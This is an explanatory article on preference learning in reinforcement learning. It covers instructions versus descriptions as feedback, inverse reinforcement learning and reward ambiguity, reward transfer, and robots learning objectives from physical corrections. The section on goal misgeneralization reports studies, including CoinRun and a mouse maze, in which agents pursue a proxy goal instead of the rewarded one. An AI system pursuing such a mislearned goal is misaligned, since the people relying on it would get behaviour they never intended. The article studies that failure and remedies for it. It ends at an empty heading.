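# Feedback about what to do and feedback about what matters in preference learning

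## Two kinds of feedback and how they are told apart

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which an AI system works out what people want from what they say and do. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down in advance as a formula, for example when deciding how a household robot should tidy one particular kitchen or which of two chatbot answers is better. People give such a system two broad kinds of feedback: feedback about what to do, such as demonstrating a task or giving a command, and feedback about what matters, such as describing what is good or bad in the world or giving the reason for a choice.

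A mushroom guide in a wood with a beginner points at a brown mushroom and says "take that one". Later she adds "the blue ones are poisonous". The beginner can act on the command at once, without understanding it. The next day, alone in another part of the wood, he can use it again only if he finds another brown mushroom; among white and yellow ones he has to guess. The remark about the blue ones may have been useless in the first patch, if nothing blue grew there, but he can apply it anywhere, even to blue mushrooms the guide has never seen, though it doesn't help him choose between white and yellow ones.

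Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, also used mushroom foraging as their example and made the same distinction between instructions, which give part of a rule for acting, and descriptions, which give information about what is rewarding.

### Policy, reward and the terms between them

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act to collect reward, has exact terms for both kinds of feedback. The definitions below follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the beginner has room in his basket for one more mushroom. There is a brown one at his feet and a yellow one further along the path.

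A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The beginner's policy might be to walk past the brown mushroom nine times in ten and pick it otherwise.

A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions by how good they are, and formally represents what matters to someone. Here it might assign 2 to picking a brown mushroom, 5 to a yellow one, −10 to a blue one and 0 to walking.

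The *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Walking on and then picking the yellow mushroom has a return of 0 + 5 = 5. Many models discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the same walk would have a return of 4.5. The other examples here don't use discounting.

The *state value* is the return an agent can expect from a situation onwards, given its policy. The term is unrelated to a person's values. For the beginner who walks on nine times in ten, the state value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. For one who always walks on, it is 5.

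The *optimal advantage* of an action is the return from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards, minus the state value under the best policy:

$$A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$$

Picking the brown mushroom has an optimal advantage of 2 − 5 = −3, and walking on has an optimal advantage of 0. The *regret* is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so picking the brown mushroom has a regret of 3.

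Reward and advantage can rank the same two actions differently. Picking the brown mushroom gives an immediate reward of 2 and walking on gives none, but walking on is the better decision. A guide who calls out "good!" as the beginner passes the brown mushroom is right about the advantage. The beginner would be wrong to conclude that walking on is rewarding in itself.

A *policy-level signal* is feedback about what to do, and directly concerns the policy. A *value-level signal* is feedback about what matters or why, and directly concerns the reward function. The table sorts common kinds of feedback into these two categories.

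| Signal | In the wood | Level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The guide fills a basket while the beginner watches | Policy | Why she picked those |
| Command | "Take that one" | Policy | What to do where that kind does not grow |
| Correction | She moves his hand to the next mushroom along | Policy | Which difference between the two she minded |
| Stop | "Stop!" as he reaches out | Policy | What to do instead |
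| Description | "The blue ones are poisonous" | Value | Which of the others to take |
| Reason | "That one, because it is young and firm" | Value | How much firmness counts against size or taste |
| Rating | "Good!" | Disputed | Whether she means the result, the decision or the progress |
| Preference label | She points to the better of two baskets | Disputed | What makes it better |
| Staged demonstration | She turns each mushroom over, slowly, before picking it | Disputed | Which movements serve the work and which the audience |

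Feedback about what matters applies to more situations than feedback about what to do, but only if teacher and learner can distinguish the same features. "The blue ones" means little to a learner who cannot see blue. *Show or Tell?* (2020), a study of teaching in a game with coloured shapes, found that colour terms made up 13.0% of the words in chat messages under full visibility and 1.7% under partial visibility. Demonstrators barely had to adapt. Most played as well as they could, and their scores did not differ significantly between the conditions.

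### Any signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for nearly everything in the table. Whatever a person does towards a robot, the robot can treat as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with the reward function the person has in mind. To apply the model, a designer has to supply two things. One is the set of choices, *C*. The person may face it openly, as with two clips side by side, or only implicitly, as with all the routes she could have demonstrated. The other is a mapping, ψ, from each option to robot behaviour. The robot needs this mapping because a reward function scores behaviour, and a sentence or the press of a button has no reward of its own. The probability that the person picks option *c\** is then

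$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

where *r* is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random; as β grows, she almost never misses the best one. If an option fits several behaviours, the model averages their rewards.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to invert the formula and update its beliefs about *r*. Suppose the beginner thinks it equally likely that yellow is worth 5 and brown 2, or the reverse. The guide looks at two walks, one ending at each mushroom, and prefers the yellow one. With β = 1, she would make that choice 95% of the time if yellow is worth more and 5% of the time if brown is, so his belief that yellow is worth more rises from 50% to 95%. With β = 0.1, he assumes she chooses less carefully, so the same choice raises his belief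 only to 57%.

For other signals, most of the modelling effort goes into defining the person's options, *C*, and the mapping from those options to robot behaviour, ψ. When a person can switch a robot off, the options are to press the button or to do nothing. Pressing it maps to the robot's route so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing maps to the route the robot was about to complete. A press is therefore treated as a preference for the first route over the second. For language, the options are all the instructions the person might have given, and each maps to the set of behaviours that fit it. The robot can then infer that "do not go into the water" is not a request to stand still, even though standing still would satisfy it, because a person who wanted that would have said so.

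On this view, commands and descriptions are both evidence about reward, and differ only in how much they reveal about it and under which assumptions. If the teacher is perfectly reliable, each choice implies a constraint that the chosen behaviour must have at least as much reward as every alternative. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints the feasible set. They also point out that a large feasible set isn't necessarily a problem, because the learner can proceed if every reward function in it recommends much the same behaviour for the task at hand. They measure how uninformative feedback is for a given use by the worst-case loss of the most cautious choice, and the same feedback can score well for one use and badly for another.

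*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, using a simulated teacher who never errs. In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one ranks a route above many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons overtook demonstrations because they can rank any two routes, while a demonstration only ranks a route above others from the same starting point.

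Even that ranking depends on the setting. In a second grid world, which contained lava, stops did better than comparisons when feedback was drawn at random. Whether the robot touched the lava mattered most, and the stops clustered just before it did, while two randomly chosen routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because some differences that matter elsewhere never come up there. For example, advice that only compares walks through a wood without blue mushrooms may not settle what to do about blue ones, however much of it is given.

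All of this depends on having the right *C* and ψ. Jeon and colleagues call implicit choice sets risky because the robot never observes them. They add that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. Researchers call this mismatch between the learner's model and the truth *misspecification*.

### Taxonomies that keep the kinds apart

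Other researchers start from what the teacher is trying to do. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions, of which intent and content level matter most here. Intent is whether the teacher is evaluating, instructing or describing, or has no intent at all, as with a grimace. Content level is whether the feedback is about a particular instance of behaviour, a feature that many instances share, or the teacher, as in "my eyesight is bad". In the paper's running example, the owner of a household robot evaluates when she says she did not like how it cleaned some furniture, instructs when she tells it to use a different cleaner, and describes when she says that wooden surfaces of this type should always get a special cleaner.

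That last example shows that "descriptive" in this taxonomy is broader than "value-level". The remark counts as a description because it is general, but it is still about what to do. General feedback often comes with a reason, but it doesn't have to. An owner could repeat the rule word for word without knowing that ordinary cleaner strips the varnish, and a robot given only the rule would not know what to do when the special cleaner runs out.

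In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) sorted language by what the teacher's approval or disapproval applies to. They had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player collected coloured shapes and the other, who could see their values, sent messages. An evaluation such as "Keep it up excellent" applies to everything the learner has just collected. An imperative such as "Top left would have been better" applies to whatever lies in that corner, and a description such as "I think Yellow is bad" applies only to yellow. Evaluations appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and imperatives in 6%. Imperatives were rare partly because spelling out the best route was harder than naming the good shapes. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as their partners improved.

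Machines can use the same kind of signal in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) identified four stages at which advice can enter learning: the reward function, the estimates of future return, the policy and the final decision. They found that some existing systems put praise into the reward function and others put it into the policy, and that instructions were also used in both ways. A designer who adds a bonus to the reward whenever the agent follows a command is treating the command as an expression of value, perhaps without noticing.

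The single model is compatible with the taxonomies. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) keeps six types of feedback in three families (evaluative, instructional and descriptive) and writes each type as a reward-rational choice. A demonstration gives inequalities, in which the chosen route is at least as good as any other, while a description gives an equation that assigns a specific reward to situations with certain features. This is the formal counterpart of the difference in the wood example. Someone has to specify the options and the mapping before the formula can be applied, and the kind of signal has to be taken into account at that stage.

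The same researchers trained agents on simulated feedback of each type in ten environments, mostly walking robots and road traffic. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally did best, and descriptions were also less affected by added noise. This is weak evidence that people should describe more, because the simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward over groups of similar situations, which no human teacher could supply. A side result from a simulated humanoid is more informative about the two levels. The reward functions learned from demonstrations matched the true one poorly, but agents trained on them performed almost as well as the experts. A learner can therefore behave correctly in situations it has already met without accurately representing what makes that behaviour right.

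### Signals that are hard to place

Ratings can be treated as feedback about what matters or about what to do, though they look like the first because they judge behavior as good or bad. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that add rewards during training, describes both approaches. TAMER picks the actions it predicts the trainer will approve of most, while Advise treats praise as a label on the policy, meaning that the action was right in that situation. The survey favors the second reading and calls it the central insight of this work that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. Jeon and colleagues take a middle position. In their model, praise means that the robot did at least as well as the person expected, so the same "good!" carries different information from a strict teacher than from a lenient one.

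Preference labels are similarly ambiguous. Most systems treat a person's choice between two clips as a judgment about which contains more reward, but the person may be judging which shows better decisions.

A demonstration is hard to classify as either kind of feedback once the demonstrator knows that someone is learning from it. A cook alone in a kitchen washes her hands after handling raw chicken. If a novice is watching, she may wash them at length and in plain view to show that raw meat must not touch the other food. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid, either for their own bonus or to show a partner where the reward was. Two of the goals could be reached by a route that revealed the target early. For those goals, people who were showing took the revealing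 route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people moving for their own bonus.

The second experiment used coloured tiles, some safe and some costing points. People playing for themselves took efficient routes. People demonstrating for someone else made detours across several safe colours and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A learner that copied the loops would pick up a pointless habit, but one that inferred a reward function did better with these demonstrations than with ordinary play, even when it used a standard method that treats every demonstration as ordinary play. Such a demonstration takes the form of policy-level feedback, but its purpose is to give value-level feedback.

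A learner can do worse by assuming that its teacher is teaching, even when that is true. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compared a learner that made this assumption with one that took demonstrations literally. The learner that assumed teaching did better with simulated teachers who followed the theory of good teaching, but the literal learner did better with real people who were trying to teach. People do not teach quite as the theory predicts, and the paper shows that the literal learner's performance drops less when its model of the teacher is inaccurate.

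### Two opposite errors

A learner can mistake a local directive for a lasting value. The guide said "take that one" because it was starting to rain and the brown mushroom was nearest. The beginner concludes that the guide prefers brown mushrooms to all others, and walks past yellow ones for the rest of the season. A robot can make the same error when it is switched off. Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that its plan had a very low reward, which is sound. But if the owner pressed the button because the telephone rang, the robot will wrongly assign a very low reward to a harmless plan. In terms of the formula, the robot has left the option the owner was actually choosing, a quiet room, out of *C* and ψ.

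The opposite error is to treat a statement of value as an order for one occasion. Told that the blue mushrooms are poisonous, the beginner puts down the one in his hand but picks another the next morning, which puts him at risk of poisoning. A robot that hears "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" unplugs itself and leaves, but returns to the same socket that evening, so its owner has to repeat herself.

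Either error can go unnoticed during the lesson, because under both readings the beginner takes the brown mushroom and leaves the blue one, as the guide wished. The readings lead to different choices *out of distribution*, in situations that differ in kind from those in the lesson, so a guide who tests him only in the first patch will find nothing wrong.

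## A demonstrated route: what behaviour leaves open about its purpose

A walker goes from her house to the station. She can follow the road, which takes 4 steps, or cross the grass, which takes 2. Each step has a penalty of 1, and each step on grass has an extra penalty of *g* because she dislikes wet shoes. The total penalty is therefore 4 for the road and 2 + 2*g* for the grass. A robot that will later plan her routes watches her take the road.

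If she always picks the route with the lower total, 4 must be less than 2 + 2*g*, so *g* is above 1. The robot would learn nothing else by watching her every day for a year, so as far as it can tell, *g* could be 2 or 5. Then she moves to a town where the road takes 8 steps and the grass still takes 2. If *g* = 2, the grass route totals 6 and the robot should send her across it. If *g* = 5, the grass route totals 12 and she is better off on the road.

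She can specify *g* exactly by saying that a step on grass is as bad as three on the road, which makes *g* equal to 2. A vaguer remark may narrow *g* less than the demonstration did. "I don't like walking on grass" only shows that *g* is above 0, and her choice of the road had already shown that it is above 1.

### Copying the route or inferring the reward

*Imitation learning* copies behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the learner fits a policy directly to the recorded situations and actions. Here that policy is "take the road", and the robot would still follow it in the new town. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function behind the behaviour, then uses it to make a new plan wherever the learner is.

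Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the second approach its standard form. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, quotes their reason: the reward function, not the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy mixes what someone wants with the facts of one place. "Take the road" depends on both the walker's dislike of grass and the road's length of 4 steps. A reward function leaves out the road's length, so a planner can use the same function for a road of a different length. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of motorway driving, where retracing an expert's path is useless because the traffic differs every time.

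This argument is about the true reward, but a robot has only the reward it inferred. Suppose it infers *g* = 2 when the true value is 5. In the new town it sends the walker over the grass, for a penalty of 12, when the penalty for the road would have been 8. A robot that merely copied her would have correctly taken the road. If the true value is 2, the copier makes the mistake, but a smaller one, because the penalty is 8 for the road and 6 for the grass.

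As long as the surroundings stay the same, the learner can do well without guessing the walker's reward correctly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm describes behaviour by its features, which here are the number of steps and the number of grass steps, and searches for a policy whose average totals match the expert's. The walker's totals are 4 and 0, and any route with those totals is as good as hers whatever *g* is. Abbeel and Ng used this to prove that the learner's performance comes close to the expert's even if it never recovers her reward. In the new town no route has totals of 4 and 0, so the proof doesn't guarantee good performance there.

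### How many rewards fit

Many rewards fit any observed policy, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the candidates, they added a preference for rewards that make the expert's choice beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and another for small rewards. The walker's margin is 2*g* − 2. The first preference raises *g* to whatever limit the designer has set and the second lowers it, so the robot's final estimate depends on the designer's settings as much as on the walker.

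Skalse and colleagues considered a demonstrator who never errs and who takes each of the best actions at least sometimes. They showed that even unlimited data on this behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that leave the same actions best in every situation. Every *g* above 1 leaves the same actions best, so the behaviour cannot distinguish between these values.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about her reward than one who makes none, provided her mistakes follow a known pattern. Suppose the walker chooses by the previous section's formula for noisy choice, with β = 1. She takes the road on 88% of days if *g* = 2 and on 99.97% if *g* = 5, so a long record of her choices reveals *g*. Skalse and colleagues proved that for such demonstrators only two kinds of change to the reward remain undetectable.

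The first is *potential shaping*. Give every place *s* a number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a bench halfway along the road has a potential of 3, with no discounting. The step to the bench adds 3 to the walker's reward, and the step away from it subtracts 3. The total reward for the route is the same as before, so she has no reason to choose a different one.

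The second concerns steps with an uncertain result. If each grass step wets her shoes half the time and carries an average extra penalty of 2, that penalty might be 2 whether or not her shoes get wet, or 4 when they do and 0 when they don't. She behaves the same way in either case. In a rainier town, where the grass always wets her shoes, the total penalty for crossing it is 6 in the first case and 10 in the second. The 8-step road has a total penalty of 8, so she would cross the grass only in the first case.

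This second ambiguity has no limit. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's possible results change in the new surroundings, a reward can be chosen that fits all the old behaviour and gives that action any average reward in the new ones. The old behaviour fixes the average under the old probabilities, but the average under the new probabilities can still be set freely. If the walker's reward were −100 for wet shoes and +96 for dry shoes on grass, she would still average −2 per step in the first town. Nobody would propose such a reward, but the demonstrations don't exclude it, so the learner has to. The proof also requires a reward that depends on how a step turns out, which a designer can rule out in advance.

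### Whether the walker is any good at getting what she wants

The example so far has assumed that the robot knows how the walker turns her preferences into a route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They call the link between a reward *R* and a policy π a planner, *p*, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and blunders. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward.

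One of the pairs that fit is the true one with both signs reversed. It describes a walker who enjoys every step, enjoys grass even more, and always chooses the route she will enjoy least. With *g* = 2, she would get 4 from the road and 6 from the grass, so she takes the road. In the new town the road would give her 8, so she takes the grass. An ordinary walker with *g* = 2 makes the same choices in both towns, and no other town would distinguish the two walkers. But a robot that adopted the reversed reward and pursued it competently would take her along the 8-step road.

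Observing her in more towns does help with a milder doubt, about how careful she is. Taking the road on 88% of days fits *g* = 2 with β = 1 and *g* = 5 with β = 0.25 equally well. In the new town, a walker with the first pair of values would take the road on 12% of days, and a walker with the second pair would take it on 73%.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the perverse walker. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The perverse account differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program. Some absurd accounts are even shorter than the sensible one. For example, "she wants nothing and just behaves like this" needs little beyond a description of the behaviour, while a sensible account also has to describe her biases. This part of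 the argument is only semi-formal, because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language and nobody has defined what counts as reasonable.

They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which they call normative assumptions, and that it can't get these from observation. They don't deny that inverse reinforcement learning works on many well-specified problems, where designers supply such an assumption, usually that people are roughly rational. Learning from speech requires an assumption too. A robot can determine *g* from the walker's sentence about grass only if it assumes she knows what she wants and means what she says.

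### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

An agent can learn the wrong purpose even when its designers give it the right reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first demonstrations. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in unfamiliar surroundings keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

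Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, against a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

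"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, much as *g* = 2 and *g* = 5 had produced the same walk. The researchers then made the end wall passable, and the results showed how hard it is to say what such an agent has learned. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it was not heading for the wall either. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values.

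Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of a level could later find them anywhere.

Such small proportions aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner of a maze. After ordinary training, the mouse still headed for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% or more of the training levels. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The paper also proves that training can fail when exceptions are rare. If returns run from 0 to 1 and only one level in a hundred separates the two goals, an agent with the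 wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can still produce that agent.

The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest, since an agent that ignores the cheese has high regret where the cheese has moved. The strongest version, which used the best possible score for each level, still worked when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training in a harder game with keys and chests. All versions rely on the designers' reward being correct in the rare levels, which the designers are least likely to have thought about.

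Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent pursues in new situations when several fit its training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one object and then another, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. One score per object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to carry over more than colour, and agents kept goals from the first stage of training through the second. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite preference in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young can predict much of how goals carry over from an agent's training history, but only for simple mazes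 so far. The two results together are a reason not to adopt a general rule such as "shape matters more than colour".

### When an inferred reward transfers

The robot could have learned more about the walker from a second town. If the road takes *L* steps and the grass 2, she takes the road only if *g* is above (*L* − 2)/2. Her route in each town therefore shows only whether *g* is above that town's threshold, which is 1 in the first town and 3 in the second. Another town with a 4-step road would have the same threshold as the first, so the robot would learn nothing new from it.

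Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this as a theorem for demonstrators with a known pattern of noise. Demonstrations from a single environment guarantee transfer of the learned reward only to slightly changed environments, while demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments guarantee transfer to any environment. Earlier results required only that the two differ in the right way, however slightly, which is enough when the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly.

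With a finite number of demonstrations, a reward that closely fits an expert's behaviour in two environments can still fail in a third. An expert prefers one of two rooms. Her actions have no effect on which room she ends up in in the first environment, and hardly any in the second. She therefore behaves almost the same as someone with the opposite preference, and the reversed reward fits almost perfectly. In a third environment, where her actions decide the room, a learner with that reward goes to the wrong one. Unlike the ambiguity in the perverse walker example, this one disappears with a better choice of second environment.

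Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner make that choice. After each demonstration, it estimates which available environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of, and requests the next demonstration there. They compared this with other methods on sets of ten small random environments. Each method got 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments. The environments in the even sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while the uneven sets included some that were much alike and others that were more distinct.

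| Method | Where the expert demonstrated | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying designed for changing surroundings | Varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward | Environments the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, inferring the reward did worse than copying, as it did for the robot that guessed *g* = 2. In the even sets, varied demonstrations helped copying nearly as much as they helped inference, so most of the improvement came from the variety. Inference did clearly better than copying only in the uneven sets, and only when the learner chose where to watch.

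In a separate test with mazes, the learner often made the surprising choice to watch the expert where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered evenly there, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. Without its warm-up phase, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of going through the mazes in turn with 100.

These conditions are favourable because the environments are tiny, the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner knows, and it knows how noisily the expert chooses. Even so, Villin and colleagues' guarantee for unfamiliar environments includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that have no effect in any of the available environments.

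Part of the loss in transfer occurs because the learner first estimates the reward and then plans with it in the new place, so any error in the estimate carries into the plan. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve the equations for both places together and prove that small errors from the first place then have a much weaker effect on the result. Their experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

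### What the demonstration has that the sentence lacks

People in the walker's position often can't state *g*. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well, which would need exact weights for following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane changes and more. People teach a young adult to drive by showing them. The walker too may know that she dislikes grass without knowing that avoiding it is worth two extra steps to her.

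A value for *g* also leaves out most of what the robot needs for the trip: that there is a road, that it leads to the station and that it takes 4 steps. The demonstration shows all of this. The Gradient describes a method, also by Abbeel and Ng, that uses this kind of information. The learner records an expert's trials and uses them to estimate what each action leads to. It then plans with that model and tries the plan out. If the plan falls short, the learner adds the new attempt to the record and plans again. The expert's trials matter a great deal for flying a helicopter, because a learner that began by exploring at random would almost certainly crash on its first flight, however well it understood what its owner wanted.

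The walker's knowledge can also mislead a robot that explains her behaviour only by her tastes. Suppose she doesn't mind grass but knows that this lawn hides a ditch. A robot that copies her avoids the ditch without any information about it, but a robot that infers a reward from her behaviour, and has no ditch in its model, concludes that she dislikes grass and may keep her off safe lawns elsewhere.

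## A push on a robot arm: fixing one movement or changing the objective

A demonstration covers a whole route, while with a correction the person lets the robot follow its own plan and steps in only where it goes wrong. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table and its path crosses an open laptop. The owner pushes the arm to one side. She may only want to fix this one movement, or she may want the arm to keep drinks away from laptops from now on.

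A standard controller does not account for the second possibility. Under *impedance control*, the arm behaves as if a spring joined it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes, which keeps people safe, and returns to the path when they let go. If the path crosses the laptop, the owner has to hold the arm aside until the cup is past. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. Their robot uses the push as evidence about the objective and changes its plan for the rest of the task.

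### From a push to a new weight

The designer first gives the robot a list of features, such as the length of the path and its distance from the laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, but the robot does not know the weights the owner has in mind.

Let *d* be the size of the arm's detour around the laptop, in tens of centimetres. The longer path has a penalty of *d*², and each unit of distance from the laptop is worth θ, so the total reward is θ*d* − *d*² and the best detour is θ/2. The robot starts with θ = 0, so it plans to go straight over the laptop. The owner wants a detour of 20 cm, which is the best detour when θ = 4.

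When she pushes, the robot works out what path she seems to want. Her force acts at one moment, but moving a single point would leave a kink, so the robot bends the whole path like an elastic band with its ends fixed. Say the bent path passes the laptop at 20 cm. The robot then totals each feature along both paths and changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

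Here ξ_R is the planned path, ξ_H is the bent one, Φ gives the feature totals, and α sets how far the weights move. The distance feature is 2 on the bent path and 0 on the planned one. With α = 1, θ rises from 0 to 2, and the robot plans a new path with a detour of 10 cm. If she pushes the arm out to 20 cm again, the difference in the distance feature is 1, θ rises to 3, and the detour grows to 15 cm. A third push brings it to 17.5 cm.

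Bajcsy and colleagues derived this rule from the formula for noisy choice by adding two assumptions, that pushing takes effort from the owner and that weights near the robot's first guess are more likely than distant ones. After the first push, the most probable θ maximises 2θ − θ²/2, so it is again 2.

The robot could instead follow the bent path and leave its weights alone. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulation with a laptop. The robot that changed its weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person. The new weights also apply beyond the place where the person pushed, so the robot would go around a second laptop further along the table too.

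### The first user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people with technical backgrounds from the University of California, Berkeley. Each participant used both the learning robot and one under impedance control, in varying order. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, each starting with a different fault: the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or took it over a laptop. Participants saw the planned and desired paths beforehand and had to get the arm to follow the desired one with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with each robot.

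People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 on average, compared with 1.70 for impedance control. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

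The inference was easy because the designers had already put the right feature on the list and the robot had only one weight to learn in each task. The study therefore showed that a robot can learn a weight from a push, but it did not test whether the robot can tell which weight the push is meant to change.

### One push, several features

Suppose the owner pulls the arm 20 cm away from the laptop and accidentally brings the cup 10 cm closer to herself. If closeness to people is one of the features, the rule raises the laptop weight by 2 and the closeness weight by 1. The robot will now tend to carry cups towards her, and she has to push again to correct this. Such accidents are common with a jointed arm because it is hard to move the cup sideways without also tilting or lowering it.

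Bajcsy and three co-authors proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). The robot assumes that each push is about a single feature and updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, it would raise the laptop weight by 2 and leave the closeness weight unchanged. The owner can still teach several features during a task by correcting them at different moments.

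Losey and colleagues compared the two rules using a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but also tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated everything at once, and 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the rules gave the same result.

They also ran a study in which twelve people used both rules in two tasks. In one, the arm's only error was carrying the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table compares updating one feature at a time with updating all of them.

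| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match to the true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Cup height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

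Participants also felt that they had less to undo with the single-feature rule. The rule protected the cup angle when that was already right, but the robot learned the height somewhat less well. The rule's weak point is its assumption that the largest change is the intended one. If a push meant to lower the cup tilts it more than it lowers it, the robot changes the weight for the angle and learns nothing about the height. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is most useful when several things are wrong, which they expect in most real tasks.

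### A push about something the robot has no feature for

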